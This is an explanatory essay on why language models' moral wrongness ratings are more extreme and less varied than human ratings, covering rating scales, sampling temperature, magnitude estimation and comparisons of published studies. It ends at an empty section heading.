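# Extreme Ratings and Low Variance in Language Models' Moral Judgments

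## How moral ratings are collected from people and from language models

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers now ask these models many of the questions psychologists ask people, including how wrong it is to cheat at cards, insult a stranger or kick a dog. When people and models answer on the same numbered scale, they mostly agree on which acts are worse. But the models' average ratings tend to be closer to the ends of the scale, and a model asked the same question many times gives nearly the same number each time, while a crowd of people would disagree. These differences could mean that models judge small wrongs more harshly than people do, or only that they use the numbers differently. Deciding between these explanations requires some knowledge of how the ratings were collected.

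### Vignettes and scales

A vignette is a short description of an act, often a single sentence, that a respondent reads and then judges. Psychologists published one set of 132 vignettes, each 14 to 17 words long and beginning with "You see". In one, a man loudly tells his wife that her dinner tastes awful, and in another, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats. The set also includes acts that are odd but not wrong, such as drinking a whole cup of coffee with a stirring spoon. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) takes its vignettes and their human wrongness ratings from this set.

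To judge a vignette, the respondent picks one of a row of ordered answers, commonly called a Likert scale. The 132 vignettes use a one-sided scale with five answers, which researchers code from 0 to 4: "not at all wrong", "not too wrong", "somewhat wrong", "very wrong" and "extremely wrong". About 30 people rated each vignette. On average, they gave 3.7 to a professor who gives a student a bad grade out of dislike, 2.8 to a US ambassador who jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans, and 0.2 to the coffee drinker.

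A two-sided scale also has room for good acts. A common version runs from −4 (extremely immoral) through 0 (neutral) to +4 (extremely moral). On average, people rate yelling at a delivery man for being late about −1.6 on this scale, and lending money to a friend in a financial crisis about +2.4. Researchers choose the range. In *Value Entanglement* (2026), human participants moved a slider between −10 ("very morally wrong") and +10 ("very morally virtuous").

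The lowest and highest numbers on a scale are its endpoints, and nobody can answer beyond them. Researchers who pool studies sometimes convert one-sided ratings to the negative half of a two-sided scale, so the cat traps' rating changes from 3.6 to −3.6. This conversion assumes that "extremely wrong" on one scale means the same as "extremely immoral" on the other, and that respondents would have given the same answers if their scale had included a positive half.

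### Mean, standard deviation and correlation

Most of the argument rests on three statistics, and a small survey illustrates the first two, the mean and the standard deviation. In an example from *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), thirty people rated the statement "I don't like changes" from 1 to 5. Eight chose 1, thirteen chose 2, eight chose 3 and one chose 4. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers, which here is 62 / 30, or 2.07. The standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from the mean. It is calculated by squaring each answer's distance from the mean, adding up the squares, dividing by one less than the number of answers, and taking the square root. Here that is the square root of 19.87 / 29, or 0.83. If all thirty people had chosen 2, the standard deviation would be zero.

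The item mean for a moral vignette is the average rating over a group of people or over repeated runs of a model, and the spread is the standard deviation of those same ratings. Spread between people and spread between runs are different quantities, because people differ in upbringing, politics and mood, while runs of one model differ only by chance. In the same study, 31 models answered the question about change while playing particular survey respondents. When a model answered repeatedly as the same person, the standard deviation averaged 0.21. That is far below 0.83, but the two are different measurements, and one real person who answered the question twenty times might not vary much either.

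Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the relationship between two lists of numbers fits a straight line. If people give three bad acts mean ratings of −0.5, −1 and −2, and a model gives them −1, −2 and −4, the correlation is 1, although the model's ratings are twice as harsh. It is also 1 if the model gives −1.5, −2 and −3, one point lower throughout. The best-known result in the field is a correlation. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) cites a 2023 finding by Dillion and colleagues that ratings by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, correlated at .95 with human ratings over 464 scenarios. Even a correlation that high doesn't show whether the model rated minor wrongs as people do.

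### How a model arrives at a number

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or short strings of digits. At each step it computes a raw score for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the answer must be a single digit, the probabilities of the digits form a distribution over possible ratings, but the researcher usually sees only one draw from it.

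Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, wrote this out for a moral questionnaire with answers from 0 to 5. If z_n is the raw score of digit n, its probability at temperature T is

p_n(T) = exp(z_n / T) / [exp(z_0 / T) + exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_5 / T)]

Researchers can often set a model's temperature. High values flatten the probability distribution over the next token, and low values sharpen it. At zero, the model always produces the most probable token. The usual range is 0 to 2, though the maximum for Claude models is 1, as *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) notes.

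Sampling temperature changes how much a model's ratings vary between runs, even though the model's underlying scores stay the same. In *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025), GPT-3.5 rated the metaphor "Evolution is a lottery" and gave a probability of 0.768 to "2", 0.195 to "3" and 0.037 to "1". If those are the probabilities at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to roughly 94%, 6% and well under 1%, so nearly every run gives a 2. Raising it to 2 changes them to 58%, 29% and 13%, and the runs start to look like ratings from a group of people who disagree.

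In repeated sampling, a researcher asks a model the same question many times and treats the answers as a crowd. The researcher's choice of temperature partly sets the spread of those answers in advance. Costa and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1 for their main results, while other studies use 1. Temperature often affects the spread less than the formula implies, because many models already put nearly all the probability on one answer. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) found this with school test questions. When *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) varied the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, the models' ratings of emotions hardly changed, and the main differences were in the format and wordiness of the replies. Some newer models do not accept a temperature setting.

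Researchers can also turn a distribution into a rating in more than one way. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, tested models that return a probability for every point of the scale and compared three methods: the probability-weighted average rounded to a whole number, the most probable point, and a random draw. For the lottery metaphor, the weighted average is 2.158, which rounds to 2. The most probable point is also 2, and a random draw gives 2 about three times in four. For the same models, the full probabilities, averaged over respondents, came much closer to the human answers than the rounded numbers did.

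Ratings also depend on the wording and setting of the question. Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026), in *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, asked two models to rate how wrong an act seemed on a scale from 0 to 100 and told them to "Reply with the number only". They ran each condition 30 times at temperature 1. In four messages before the question, the user talked neutrally about their work, for example as a judge or a debt collector. The user's job made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's ratings of killing, which averaged 99.5 with a standard deviation of 0.45. GPT-4.1 mini's average rating of breaking the law differed by 36 points between the jobs that drew the most lenient and the harshest ratings.

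How researchers handle replies that aren't just a number may matter just as much for comparisons with people. In 102 of that study's 12,000 conversations, the model refused to give a rating or included it in prose, mostly for contestable acts such as breaking the law. Where Fourie and colleagues could recover a number from the prose, it was lower than in the number-only replies to the same question. Discarding the prose replies would therefore make the model look stricter about contestable acts.

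### Two findings, three explanations

The first finding is extreme item means, which lie far from the scale's neutral point or midpoint in either direction. For example, Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that ChatGPT tended to rate good acts as better and bad acts as worse than people did. The second finding is low spread, which *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) reports across many kinds of survey when researchers ask models directly for a number.

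One explanation is that the models really are stricter than people about minor wrongs, the acts that people on average call somewhat wrong. Another is that models and people judge acts in much the same way but express those judgments differently. The model's ratings could be stretched, meaning they are the human ratings multiplied by a factor above 1, or shifted, meaning they are lower for every act by about the same amount. The remaining possibility is that the method produces the pattern, through the prompt wording, the temperature, the way ratings are read from the probabilities, or the discarding of some replies.

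The four acts below show how the explanations predict different ratings. The human column gives rounded averages from psychology studies on the −4 to +4 scale. The model columns are invented for illustration, using a stretch of 1.5 and a shift of one point, with ratings cut off at −4.

| Act | People | Stricter about minor wrongs | Stretch | Shift | Most common human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
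| Buying a loaf of bread every day (neutral) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Yelling at a late delivery man (minor wrong) | −1.6 | −2.5 | −2.4 | −2.6 | −1 or −2 |
| Putting broken glass in children's cereal (grave wrong) | −3.7 | −3.7 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Lending money to a friend in crisis (good act) | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 2 or 3 |

The minor wrong cannot distinguish strictness, stretch and shift on its own, because all three predict ratings within 0.2 of each other. The grave wrong is not much better, because people already rate it close to the endpoint, which leaves little room for a model's rating to be more extreme. The good act and the neutral act do separate the explanations. A stretch raises the rating of the good act, while a shift lowers it and also makes buying bread slightly immoral, which is hard to interpret as a moral opinion. Neutral acts and grave crimes can therefore serve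 as anchor items, which are scenarios whose moral standing is agreed and which can be used to align two raters' scales.

Real strictness can also vary by type of wrong. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models judged harm, unfairness and coercion more harshly than people did, but disloyalty, disobedience and impurity more mildly. Stretching or shifting all the ratings in the same way would not produce this pattern.

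The last column covers one version of the third explanation, in which the model gives the answer most people would choose. Suppose that 21 of 30 people give the broken glass a −4 and nine give it a −3. Their mean is −3.7, but the most common answer is −4. A model that gave −4 every time would be more extreme than the average person and show no variance, even if its moral outlook were the same as theirs. This would explain both findings for grave wrongs. It would not push ratings of minor wrongs in any particular direction, because people's answers there fall on both sides of the average. Other faults of method leave no fixed pattern over the four acts. If they cause the gap, it should change when the researcher changes the question, and the results of Fourie and colleagues suggest that it will change most for minor and disputed wrongs.

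Stretching people's ratings also doesn't explain the low spread. Multiplying every rating by 1.5 multiplies the distances between ratings by 1.5 too, so away from the endpoints of the scale, people would disagree by more points. The low spread probably needs a separate explanation from the extreme averages.

Much of the available data comes from one-sided scales, which don't measure how good an act is, so the bottom row of the table doesn't apply. On these scales, stretching ratings away from "not at all wrong" leaves neutral acts near zero, raises minor wrongs, and raises grave wrongs only until they reach the top of the scale. Greater strictness about minor wrongs would produce almost exactly the same ratings.

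## What a wrongness rating measures in people

A person's rating of how wrong an act is depends heavily on what else the person has in mind, and partly on how that person tends to use numbers. As a result, a rating often doesn't stand for a fixed amount of wrongness the way 16 degrees stands for a fixed temperature. This complicates comparisons between models' ratings and people's average ratings. If people give yelling at a late delivery man an average of −1.6 and a model gives it −2.5, the model may not be harsher by almost a point.

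### A prank and a war crime

*How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* (Chituc, Crockett and Scholl, 2026) describes nine experiments comparing a prank that humiliated its victim with an internationally recognised war crime involving murder. On ordinary labelled scales, people's ratings could make the prank look as immoral as the war crime, or even worse.

Presumably few of the participants would have defended that ranking. The meaning of a word like "immoral" depends on the comparison class. In posts about the paper, Chituc (2025) gave the example of someone who has a small house and a big dog. The dog is still smaller than the house, because "big" means big for a dog. In the same way, someone who reads only about the prank probably compares it with other pranks, and it is a very bad one. Someone who reads only about the war crime compares it with other atrocities. Both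 can sensibly pick a high number, but the numbers aren't on the same scale. According to Chituc, ordinary ratings put the war crime above the prank only when participants saw the two together.

Seeing two acts together doesn't always produce an obviously better answer, though. *Moral preference reversals* reports six studies, with 719 participants in total, on dilemmas in which someone kills one person to save others. In one version the killer acts directly and saves many people. In the other, the killer acts through an intervening mechanism and saves only a few. People rated the direct killing as worse when they evaluated the cases separately, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they evaluated them together.

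People do seem to have a graded sense of severity, even though their ratings are unstable. In *Moral severity is represented as a domain-general magnitude* (2017), participants saw every possible pair from a set of 20 moral violations and chose the more severe one each time. They decided faster when the two violations were further apart in severity, a distance effect that also appears when people compare sizes or quantities. So people's judgments of severity may be fairly orderly, even if a rating of one act in isolation measures them poorly.

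### How magnitude estimation works

Chituc and colleagues got rid of the strange ranking by using magnitude estimation, which the psychologist S. S. Stevens developed in the 1950s to measure sensations such as brightness. *On the difficulty to think in ratios* (Mertens, Mertens and Lerche, 2021) describes the usual procedure. The researcher shows a reference light and gives it an arbitrary number, such as 10. The participant then rates another light in proportion, such as 20 if it seems twice as bright or 5 if it seems half as bright. There is no highest number. A Hanover College teaching page calls the reference the modulus and also describes a simpler version without one, in which participants choose their own numbers.

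To measure wrongness, the researcher replaces the reference light with a reference act. Suppose stealing a wallet counts as 10. A participant who finds the prank four times as bad answers 40, and one who finds the war crime 500 times as bad answers 5,000. Even if neither participant saw the other's scenario, the researcher can compare their answers because both used the stolen wallet as their reference. Because a few people give enormous numbers, researchers usually average the answers with the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n answers. For answers of 20, 50 and 400, the geometric mean is about 74, while the ordinary mean is about 157.

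When participants rated the scenarios against an explicit moral benchmark, they judged the war crime clearly worse than the prank, whether they rated the two together or apart. The method, called magnitude estimation, also changed a result on moral luck, the puzzle of whether people deserve more blame when something beyond their control turns out badly. For example, two drivers may be equally careful, but a child runs in front of only one of them. Chituc and colleagues replaced the Likert scale in a recent study of such judgments with magnitude estimation and reached essentially the opposite conclusion. We can't tell from one reversal how many other findings in moral psychology would reverse, but the problem clearly extends beyond a pair of scenarios picked to expose it.

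An open-ended scale also lets people express how far apart two wrongs are. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* compared open-ended ratings with Likert ratings. In the United States, the worst harm, child exploitation imagery, averaged 4.68 on a Likert scale whose top answer was "extremely upsetting", and the mildest, engagement abuse, averaged 2.48, a ratio of 1.88. When participants could write any number, the ratio was almost 15. Part of the difference may come from the questions, since the open-ended ones asked about punishment and urgency, while the Likert scale asked how upsetting the content was. The Likert ratio is also arbitrary, because numbering the same answers one point lower would have made it 2.49.

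Magnitude estimation has its own distortions. Stevens found that perceived intensity follows a power law, ψ(I) = k·I^a, where I is the physical intensity, k is a constant and a is an exponent that depends on the sense. For brightness, the exponent is roughly 0.3, so a light with eight times the physical intensity looks only about twice as bright. But Mertens and colleagues point out that researchers have reported exponents for loudness from .24 to .85. The exponents depend on the range of stimuli in the experiment and on whether the reference stimulus is near the middle or an end of that range. The problem is worse for wrongness, because there is no physical intensity to check the answers against.

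People also find it hard to think in ratios. When the reference is 10, ratings below it must fit between 0 and 10, while ratings above it have no upper limit. Mertens and colleagues tested whether this asymmetry matters by reversing the scale, so that smaller numbers meant brighter lights. The 20 participants gave more extreme ratings to bright lights and less extreme ratings to dark lights than on the standard scale, probably because people partly think in distances from the reference instead of ratios. If the reference is a grave crime, every minor wrong has to be rated in the limited range below it, so a researcher interested in rudeness or small lies would do better with a mild reference.

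A bounded scale can have benchmarks too. In *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, 151 undergraduates rated wrongness from 0 to 100 with six reference crimes marked on the scale. These included noise disturbance at 1, an assault with a lead pipe causing injury at 10, a fatal stabbing at 35 and a bomb that kills twenty people at 70. Being rude to a waiter would presumably get a very low number. In the study by Fourie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave killing an average of 99.5, also on a scale from 0 to 100, but that scale didn't have to reserve its upper range for crimes like the bombing, so we could learn almost nothing about who condemns killing more by comparing 99.5 with 35.

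### The order of the acts

The order in which people see several acts affects how they judge them. *Reluctance to Downplay*, a paper in *Psychological Science* with seven experiments and 6,075 US adults, found that people readily condemn a second act more than the first when it is worse. When the second act is the lesser wrong, their judgments of the two differ less, and they often condemn both equally. Simple contrast would instead make a lesser wrong look milder after a terrible one.

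*Reluctance to Downplay Harm*, an earlier version of the work by Geiser, Silver and Small, gives figures for an experiment in which 1,168 people rated, from 0 to 10, how much punishment the comedian Louis CK and the film producer Harvey Weinstein deserved for sexual misconduct. Louis CK's case was the less serious.

| Order | Louis CK | Harvey Weinstein | Difference | Gave identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
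| Louis CK first | 4.9 | 7.8 | 2.9 | 6% |
| Weinstein first | 5.5 | 7.6 | 2.1 | 17% |

Most of the change was in the lesser case. Louis CK's recommended punishment rose by 0.6 points when he came second, while Weinstein's moved by only 0.2. The direction of the question had a similar effect. In another experiment, people compared pairs such as a drunk driver who killed three people and one who killed one person. They were more likely to recommend equal punishment when asked which offender deserved less than when asked which deserved more.

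*Reluctance to Downplay* attributes the asymmetry to people's wish not to appear to have bad character, since calling one wrong less bad than another can sound like making excuses for it. The asymmetry was larger for judgments that reflect on moral character and for wrongs that seem especially important to condemn, which supports this explanation. So a harsh rating of a lesser wrong may partly express a wish not to look lenient. A rater with that wish would seem stricter about lesser wrongs than one without it, even if they privately agreed about how bad each act was.

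People also seem to compress differences among bad acts more than among good ones. In *Is an eye truly for an eye?*, Tan, Anderson and Basu ran four experiments in which 1,617 participants compared two agents who did similar acts of different sizes. The same difference in size changed judgments of moral responsibility more when the acts were good than when they were bad. If people's ratings of bad acts are more compressed than their ratings of good acts, a model that differs from people only in how it uses numbers may need separate stretch factors for good and bad acts.

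### Habits in using the scale

Some differences between raters come from extreme response style, the habit of choosing the endpoints of a scale whatever the question is about. This habit varies between individuals and, on average, between countries, so survey researchers are careful when comparing raw averages between people or countries. Someone with this habit might give −4 to anything clearly wrong and +4 to anything clearly good, while a more cautious person with the same views might rarely go past −3 or +3.

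The habit of choosing endpoints can also affect the spread. If people with this habit disagree about an act, their ratings will land on both ends of the scale and the standard deviation will be large. If they all agree that the act is wrong, they will all answer −4 and the standard deviation will be zero. A model with a strong version of the habit would therefore show both extreme item means and almost no spread on acts that nobody defends, but it would also give −4 to yelling at the delivery man. Averages between the human average and the endpoint, such as −2.5, need a milder version of the habit or some other explanation.

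Differences between groups can also be artefacts of the scale. Chituc and Scholl (2025), in *The El Greco Fallacy, this Time with Feeling*, studied the claim that women experience anger more intensely than men. In four experiments, they reproduced the difference on ordinary labelled scales, but it disappeared on the general Labeled Magnitude Scale, which psychophysicists designed for comparing groups. *Spacetop* describes a version of that scale with labels spaced unevenly over 180 degrees, with "strong" at 64, "very strong" at 98, and "strongest sensation of any kind" at the endpoint. Everyone therefore judges anger against their strongest experience of anything, instead of against other episodes of anger.

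The title refers to the painter El Greco, whose figures are oddly elongated. One theory was that astigmatism made him see the world stretched. But he would have seen his canvas stretched too, and the two distortions would have cancelled out. Similarly, if one group felt all anger more intensely, "very intense" would also mean something more intense to them, and their ratings would match everyone else's.

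If the same argument applies to morality, a rater who found every wrong twice as bad as other people do, and whose understanding of the labels shifted in proportion, would give ordinary ratings. A labelled scale would not detect uniform strictness, and a uniform gap in ratings would have to come from something else, such as a difference in how the raters use the labels. Strictness about only minor wrongs could still show up, because it changes how they compare with grave ones. We can't assume that a language model understands labels in the way this argument requires, but we also can't assume that its average ratings directly measure severity.

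### The extremity score

Some of the extremity in human ratings comes from the question people are asked. In the first experiment of *The Importance of Moral Construal* (Van Bavel, Packer and colleagues, 2012), 44 undergraduates rated actions ranging from murder to riding a bike. They rated how morally good or bad each action was, and how good or bad it would be for them personally, which the paper calls a pragmatic evaluation.

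To compare the two, the researchers gave each rating an extremity score by subtracting the overall mean rating, 4.05, and squaring the result. A rating of 5 scores (5 − 4.05)², or 0.90, while a 6 scores 3.80 and a 2 scores 4.20. Squaring gives ratings far from the mean much more weight than near ones. It also assigns the same score to ratings equally far above and below the mean, so the score can't distinguish harsher ratings of bad acts from more generous ratings of good acts.

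Moral evaluations averaged 5.85 on this score and pragmatic ones 5.59. The p-value was .067, so a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time if the type of evaluation made no difference. The square roots are 2.42 and 2.36, so a typical moral rating was only about 0.05 points further from the mean than a typical pragmatic one. Van Bavel and colleagues conclude from all three of their experiments that moral evaluations are more extreme, but an effect of this size could not explain a one-point gap between a model and people.

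The moral term used in a question also has a small effect on people's judgments. *It's not right but it's permitted* gave people 15 moral scenarios and varied the term. Judgments differed significantly between terms, but the choice of term accounted for only about 2% of the variance.

The way researchers analyse ratings can affect what they find. Averaging assumes that every step on a scale is the same size, so that the distance from "not too wrong" to "somewhat wrong" equals the distance from "very wrong" to "extremely wrong". *Measuring the intensity of emotions* lists limited resolution and a fairly large amount of random error among the main weaknesses of such scales. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) reanalysed an earlier study that had found no difference between kinds of wrong in how much the wrongdoer's intent matters. Treating the ratings as ordered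 categories, without assuming equal steps, made the difference significant.

### Single questions and lists

Two raters' averages can therefore differ even when their moral views don't, and the first thing to check is whether they saw the same set of acts. In vignette studies, people usually rate a series of acts in one sitting, so a rude remark may come just after a stabbing. A model that receives each vignette in a fresh conversation has no other act to compare it with, which puts it closer to the people who saw only the prank. If models respond to isolation as people do, they will rate minor wrongs too close to grave ones, which will look just like strictness about minor wrongs.

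When acts are rated in a list, their order may affect a model's ratings as much as it affects people's. The cleanest comparison gives the model and the people the same acts in the same arrangement. Rating each act alone and in lists with different orders would show how much the arrangement affects the ratings.

Another option is to put examples in the prompt. *GPT as participant*, a technical guide to collecting moral judgments from OpenAI's GPT-3, recommends including examples that cover the extremes of the scale, partly to "calibrate the ratings appropriately". These examples do for a model roughly what a reference crime does for a person. But if the example ratings come from people, they also show the model how people use the scale. Close agreement with human ratings would then be weak evidence of how the model would have rated minor wrongs without the examples.

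## Comparisons of average ratings, scenario by scenario

In 2023, Danica Dillion and three colleagues found the .95 correlation between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's using a prompt that included example scenarios with ratings. The model then rated 464 scenarios, ranging from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone. The correlation was consistent across age groups and genders. Many readers took this as a sign that a model might replace human participants in some studies.

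The examples helped GPT-3.5 use the scale as people do, and a correlation can't show whether its ratings are stretched or shifted relative to people's. Later studies that compare the ratings scenario by scenario are therefore more informative.

### What a correlation of .99 can hide

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* repeated the comparison with thirty of the scenarios. Some of the 374 American participants rated the original versions from −4 to +4, and the others rated reworded versions. Four models rated both: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and Centaur, a version of Llama further trained on about ten million human answers from 160 psychology experiments. The prompts again contained rated examples, and each model answered ten times. On the original wordings, the models' average ratings correlated with the human averages at .97 to .99.

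A correlation of .99 is easy to reach on this set, because people rated sixteen of the thirty acts as clearly good and fourteen as clearly bad, with nothing in between. A rater who gave +4 to every good act and −4 to every bad one would also correlate with the human averages at .99. GPT-4o-mini's correlation with people falls to .56 among the fourteen bad acts and to about −.09 among the sixteen good ones. Correlations drop when the range narrows, so these figures shouldn't be read as failure. Still, most of the .99 comes from telling good acts from bad ones. The 464 scenarios of 2023 included milder acts, which makes .95 on that set harder to reach than .99 on this one.

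The paper also published the averages themselves, so we can see where the gaps are. These are some of them:

| Act | People | GPT-4o-mini | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whipping a pony for breaking loose | −1.96 | −3.58 | −1.62 |
| Copying a classmate's exam answers | −2.24 | −3.80 | −1.56 |
| Closing the lift door on an elderly neighbour | −2.36 | −3.47 | −1.11 |
| Executing surrendering enemy troops | −2.49 | −4.00 | −1.51 |
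| Spreading a false rumour that a colleague was a sex worker | −3.14 | −3.85 | −0.71 |
| Shaking a baby until it has brain damage | −3.49 | −4.00 | −0.51 |
| Paying off debts before buying things for oneself | 2.56 | 3.70 | +1.14 |
| Trying to find the owner of a lost briefcase | 3.36 | 3.64 | +0.28 |

GPT-4o-mini's average rating was further from zero than the human average for 29 of the 30 acts, even though the model had been given rated examples. On average it rated the bad acts 1.11 points lower than people did and the good acts 0.69 points higher.

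The gaps are largest for the acts that people rated least extremely. The average gap is 1.49 points for the five mildest wrongs and 0.71 for the five gravest. Among the good acts, it is 1.28 for the four that people praised least and 0.39 for the five they praised most. A simple explanation for both patterns is that GPT-4o-mini rates nearly everything close to ±3.8, so the gap depends mostly on how far people's ratings were from the end of the scale. This is simpler than attributing the first pattern to strictness about minor wrongs and the second to unusual generosity about minor kindnesses.

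GPT-4o-mini's ratings are extreme but less graded than people's, so they are also not quite a stretched version of people's ratings. A straight line fitted to the two sets of averages has a slope of 1.3 across all thirty acts, but only 0.2 within the bad acts. When people rate one wrong a full point worse than another, the model rates it about a fifth of a point worse. A true stretch would have a slope above 1 within the bad acts too, at least until the ratings reached −4.

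Some asymmetry remains. The model's ratings covered about 89% of the distance from the human average to the end of the scale for bad acts, and about 69% for good acts. This could reflect a little real harshness in addition to the model's use of extreme ratings. But in one odd case among the good acts, giving a coat to someone who is cold, the model's ten answers had a standard deviation of 2.47, which is consistent with nine answers near 3.8 and one of −4. Without that −4, the 69% would be about 74%, so I wouldn't conclude much from the asymmetry.

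### Human averages are not clean either

Some of the gap comes from the human ratings. Almost everyone thinks that shaking a baby until it has brain damage is extremely wrong, yet the average human rating was −3.49, with a standard deviation of 1.61. Ratings of −4 and −3 alone can't produce a standard deviation above about 0.5, so some people must have given much higher ratings. If one person in twenty picked +4 by mistake and everyone else picked −4, the average would be −3.6 and the standard deviation 1.74, which is close to the actual figures. The researchers had already removed people who failed an attention check.

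Careless answers pull every human average towards the middle, which makes a model that reads the scale correctly each time look more extreme than people. The size of this effect depends on the sample. When another group of Americans rated the same thirty scenarios in a later study, the average standard deviation was 1.30, compared with 1.58 in the first group. But carelessness can't explain the whole gap between the model and people, because almost a quarter of the participants would have had to answer at random to shrink all the averages by a factor of 1.3.

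The human average can also hide disagreement. People's ratings of executing surrendering troops had a standard deviation of 2.37, the largest among the original thirty, but their average was almost the same as for closing the lift door. This resembles the prank and the war crime, except that here each participant rated all the acts. GPT-4o-mini rated the execution half a point below closing the lift door. Most people would probably agree with that if asked to compare the two directly.

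### Sixty scenarios and the count of distinct values

A team led by Matthew Grizzard compared two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with 940 people on 60 good, bad and neutral scenarios. Ohio State University reports clear gaps between the models and people on 52 of the 60. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better.

The ratings of neutral acts are evidence against a downward shift, which would have made these acts look slightly immoral. They are also evidence against general harshness, although a model could be harsh about minor wrongs without being harsh about neutral acts.

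The same study found that one model used only nine different scores across the 60 scenarios and the other only 16, while the human ratings had 57 different values. The university presents this as a sign that ChatGPT lacks nuance, but most of the difference comes from averaging many people's ratings. If 100 people rate each scenario in whole numbers from −4 to +4, the average can take 801 different values. Sixty averages drawn at random from those values, each equally likely, would include about 58 different ones, close to the human count. A single person rating the same scenarios could use at most nine. If Grizzard's team used that scale, the model with nine distinct scores used every answer available to it.

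The comparison could be unfair to the models, depending on how the team produced the models' ratings, which the university's summary does not describe. Sixteen distinct values would require either decimals or averages over several runs. The summary also calls the ratings "predictions", so the models may have been estimating how people would answer rather than giving their own ratings.

In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how moral it would be to hand an employee over to smugglers to save the other employees. About 30% chose 1, and 33% chose 5, 6 or 7. The human average works out to about 3.4, while ChatGPT answered 2 and Claude Sonnet answered 3. A model can also be much milder than most people. When rating the choice to do nothing, 60.3% of participants chose 1, but Sonnet chose 4.

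There is better evidence that models bunch their ratings together. GPT-4o-mini's scores in the table above are averages over ten runs, so they could have taken many values. Yet its scores for all fourteen bad acts lie between −3.47 and −4.00, while the human averages range from −1.96 to −3.49.

### When opposite errors cancel

In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments—With the Right Prompts*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison with newer models. They took 72 scenarios from the 2023 set and wrote an altered version of each, varying how much help or harm the act caused, how vulnerable the affected person was, and whether the act was intentional. A sample of 727 people, matched to the US population on age, gender and ethnicity, rated the scenarios. Four models also gave their own ratings, from −4 to +4. Most of the paper concerns prompts that ask models to describe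 the distribution of human answers, but it also reports average ratings.

Besides the correlation, the paper reports the mean squared error, which is the average across scenarios of the squared difference between the model's rating and the average human rating. The square root of this error is the typical size of the difference in scale points.

| Model | Correlation, 2023 scenarios | Correlation, new scenarios | Mean squared error, 2023 scenarios | Mean squared error, new scenarios |
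|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .97 | .89 | 1.56 | 2.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .97 | .94 | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| GPT-5 | .98 | .95 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Qwen-3-32B | .97 | .95 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

Over all 144 scenarios, the correlations ranged from .93 for GPT-3.5 to .97 for GPT-5. The mean squared errors ranged from 1.92 for GPT-3.5 to 0.57 for Qwen-3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The typical error was therefore about 1.4 points for GPT-3.5, 1.0 for GPT-5 and 0.75 for Qwen.

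All four models differed from the human averages by more than chance would explain. Dillion and colleagues rightly caution that a statistically significant difference needn't matter in practice, since two halves of the human sample also differed from each other by 0.23 points on average. But the models' errors are much larger. If the differences between the halves follow a bell curve, they correspond to a mean squared error of about 0.08. Qwen's error is about seven times that, and GPT-5's is twelve times.

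To test whether each model leaned in one direction, the researchers compared its average rating over all the scenarios in a set with the human average. Only GPT-3.5 did, and only on the 2023 scenarios, which it rated about 0.4 points lower than people did. GPT-5's average on those scenarios was nearly identical to the human average, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference from −0.22 to 0.23. The researchers suggest that newer models may be less prone to over- or underestimating human moral judgments.

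This test can't detect that a model's ratings are too extreme when the scenarios include both good and bad acts. Suppose people rate one act −2 and another +2, and a model rates them −3 and +3. Both of the model's ratings are a point too extreme, but the differences of −1 and +1 average to zero.

On the thirty original scenarios from the earlier study, GPT-4o-mini's ratings differed from the human averages by 0.89 points on average and were more extreme on 29 of the 30. Because the model rated the bad acts too low and the good acts too high, the average signed difference is only −0.15. The test that Dillion and colleagues used would give t = −0.81 here, which is far from significant, so the model would wrongly appear unbiased.

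The published results for the 144 scenarios include no regression slopes, which would show a stretch directly. The other figures still reveal something, because the mean squared error can be split into three parts:

MSE = (M − H)² + (s_M − s_H)² + 2 · s_M · s_H · (1 − r)

M and H are the model's and people's average ratings over all the scenarios, s_M and s_H are the standard deviations of their item means across scenarios, and r is the correlation between the two sets of item means. The first part reflects how much higher or lower the model's ratings are than people's on average, the second reflects any difference in how much the two sets of item means vary, and the third reflects imperfect agreement about which acts are better or worse.

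For GPT-5 on the 2023 scenarios, the first part of the error is about zero and r is .98. On a scale from −4 to +4, neither standard deviation can exceed 4. If GPT-5's ratings had the same spread as people's, the error could be at most 2 × 4 × 4 × 0.02, or 0.64, or about 0.80 if r were .975 before rounding. The actual error is 0.90, so the spread of GPT-5's ratings must differ from that of people's, even though the test of direction found nothing.

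The formula alone doesn't determine whether GPT-5's range was wider or narrower than people's. If people's averages in this set varied as much as in the thirty scenarios of the earlier study, GPT-5's range was either about 1.2 times or about 0.7 times theirs. Given how the other OpenAI models behaved, the wider range is much more likely. Under the same assumption, Qwen's error would be about 0.5 if it used exactly the human range, and its actual error is 0.53. So Qwen's ratings may not be stretched at all, and only particular models may give extreme ratings. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so these results don't cover the strongest current models.

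### Different kinds of wrong

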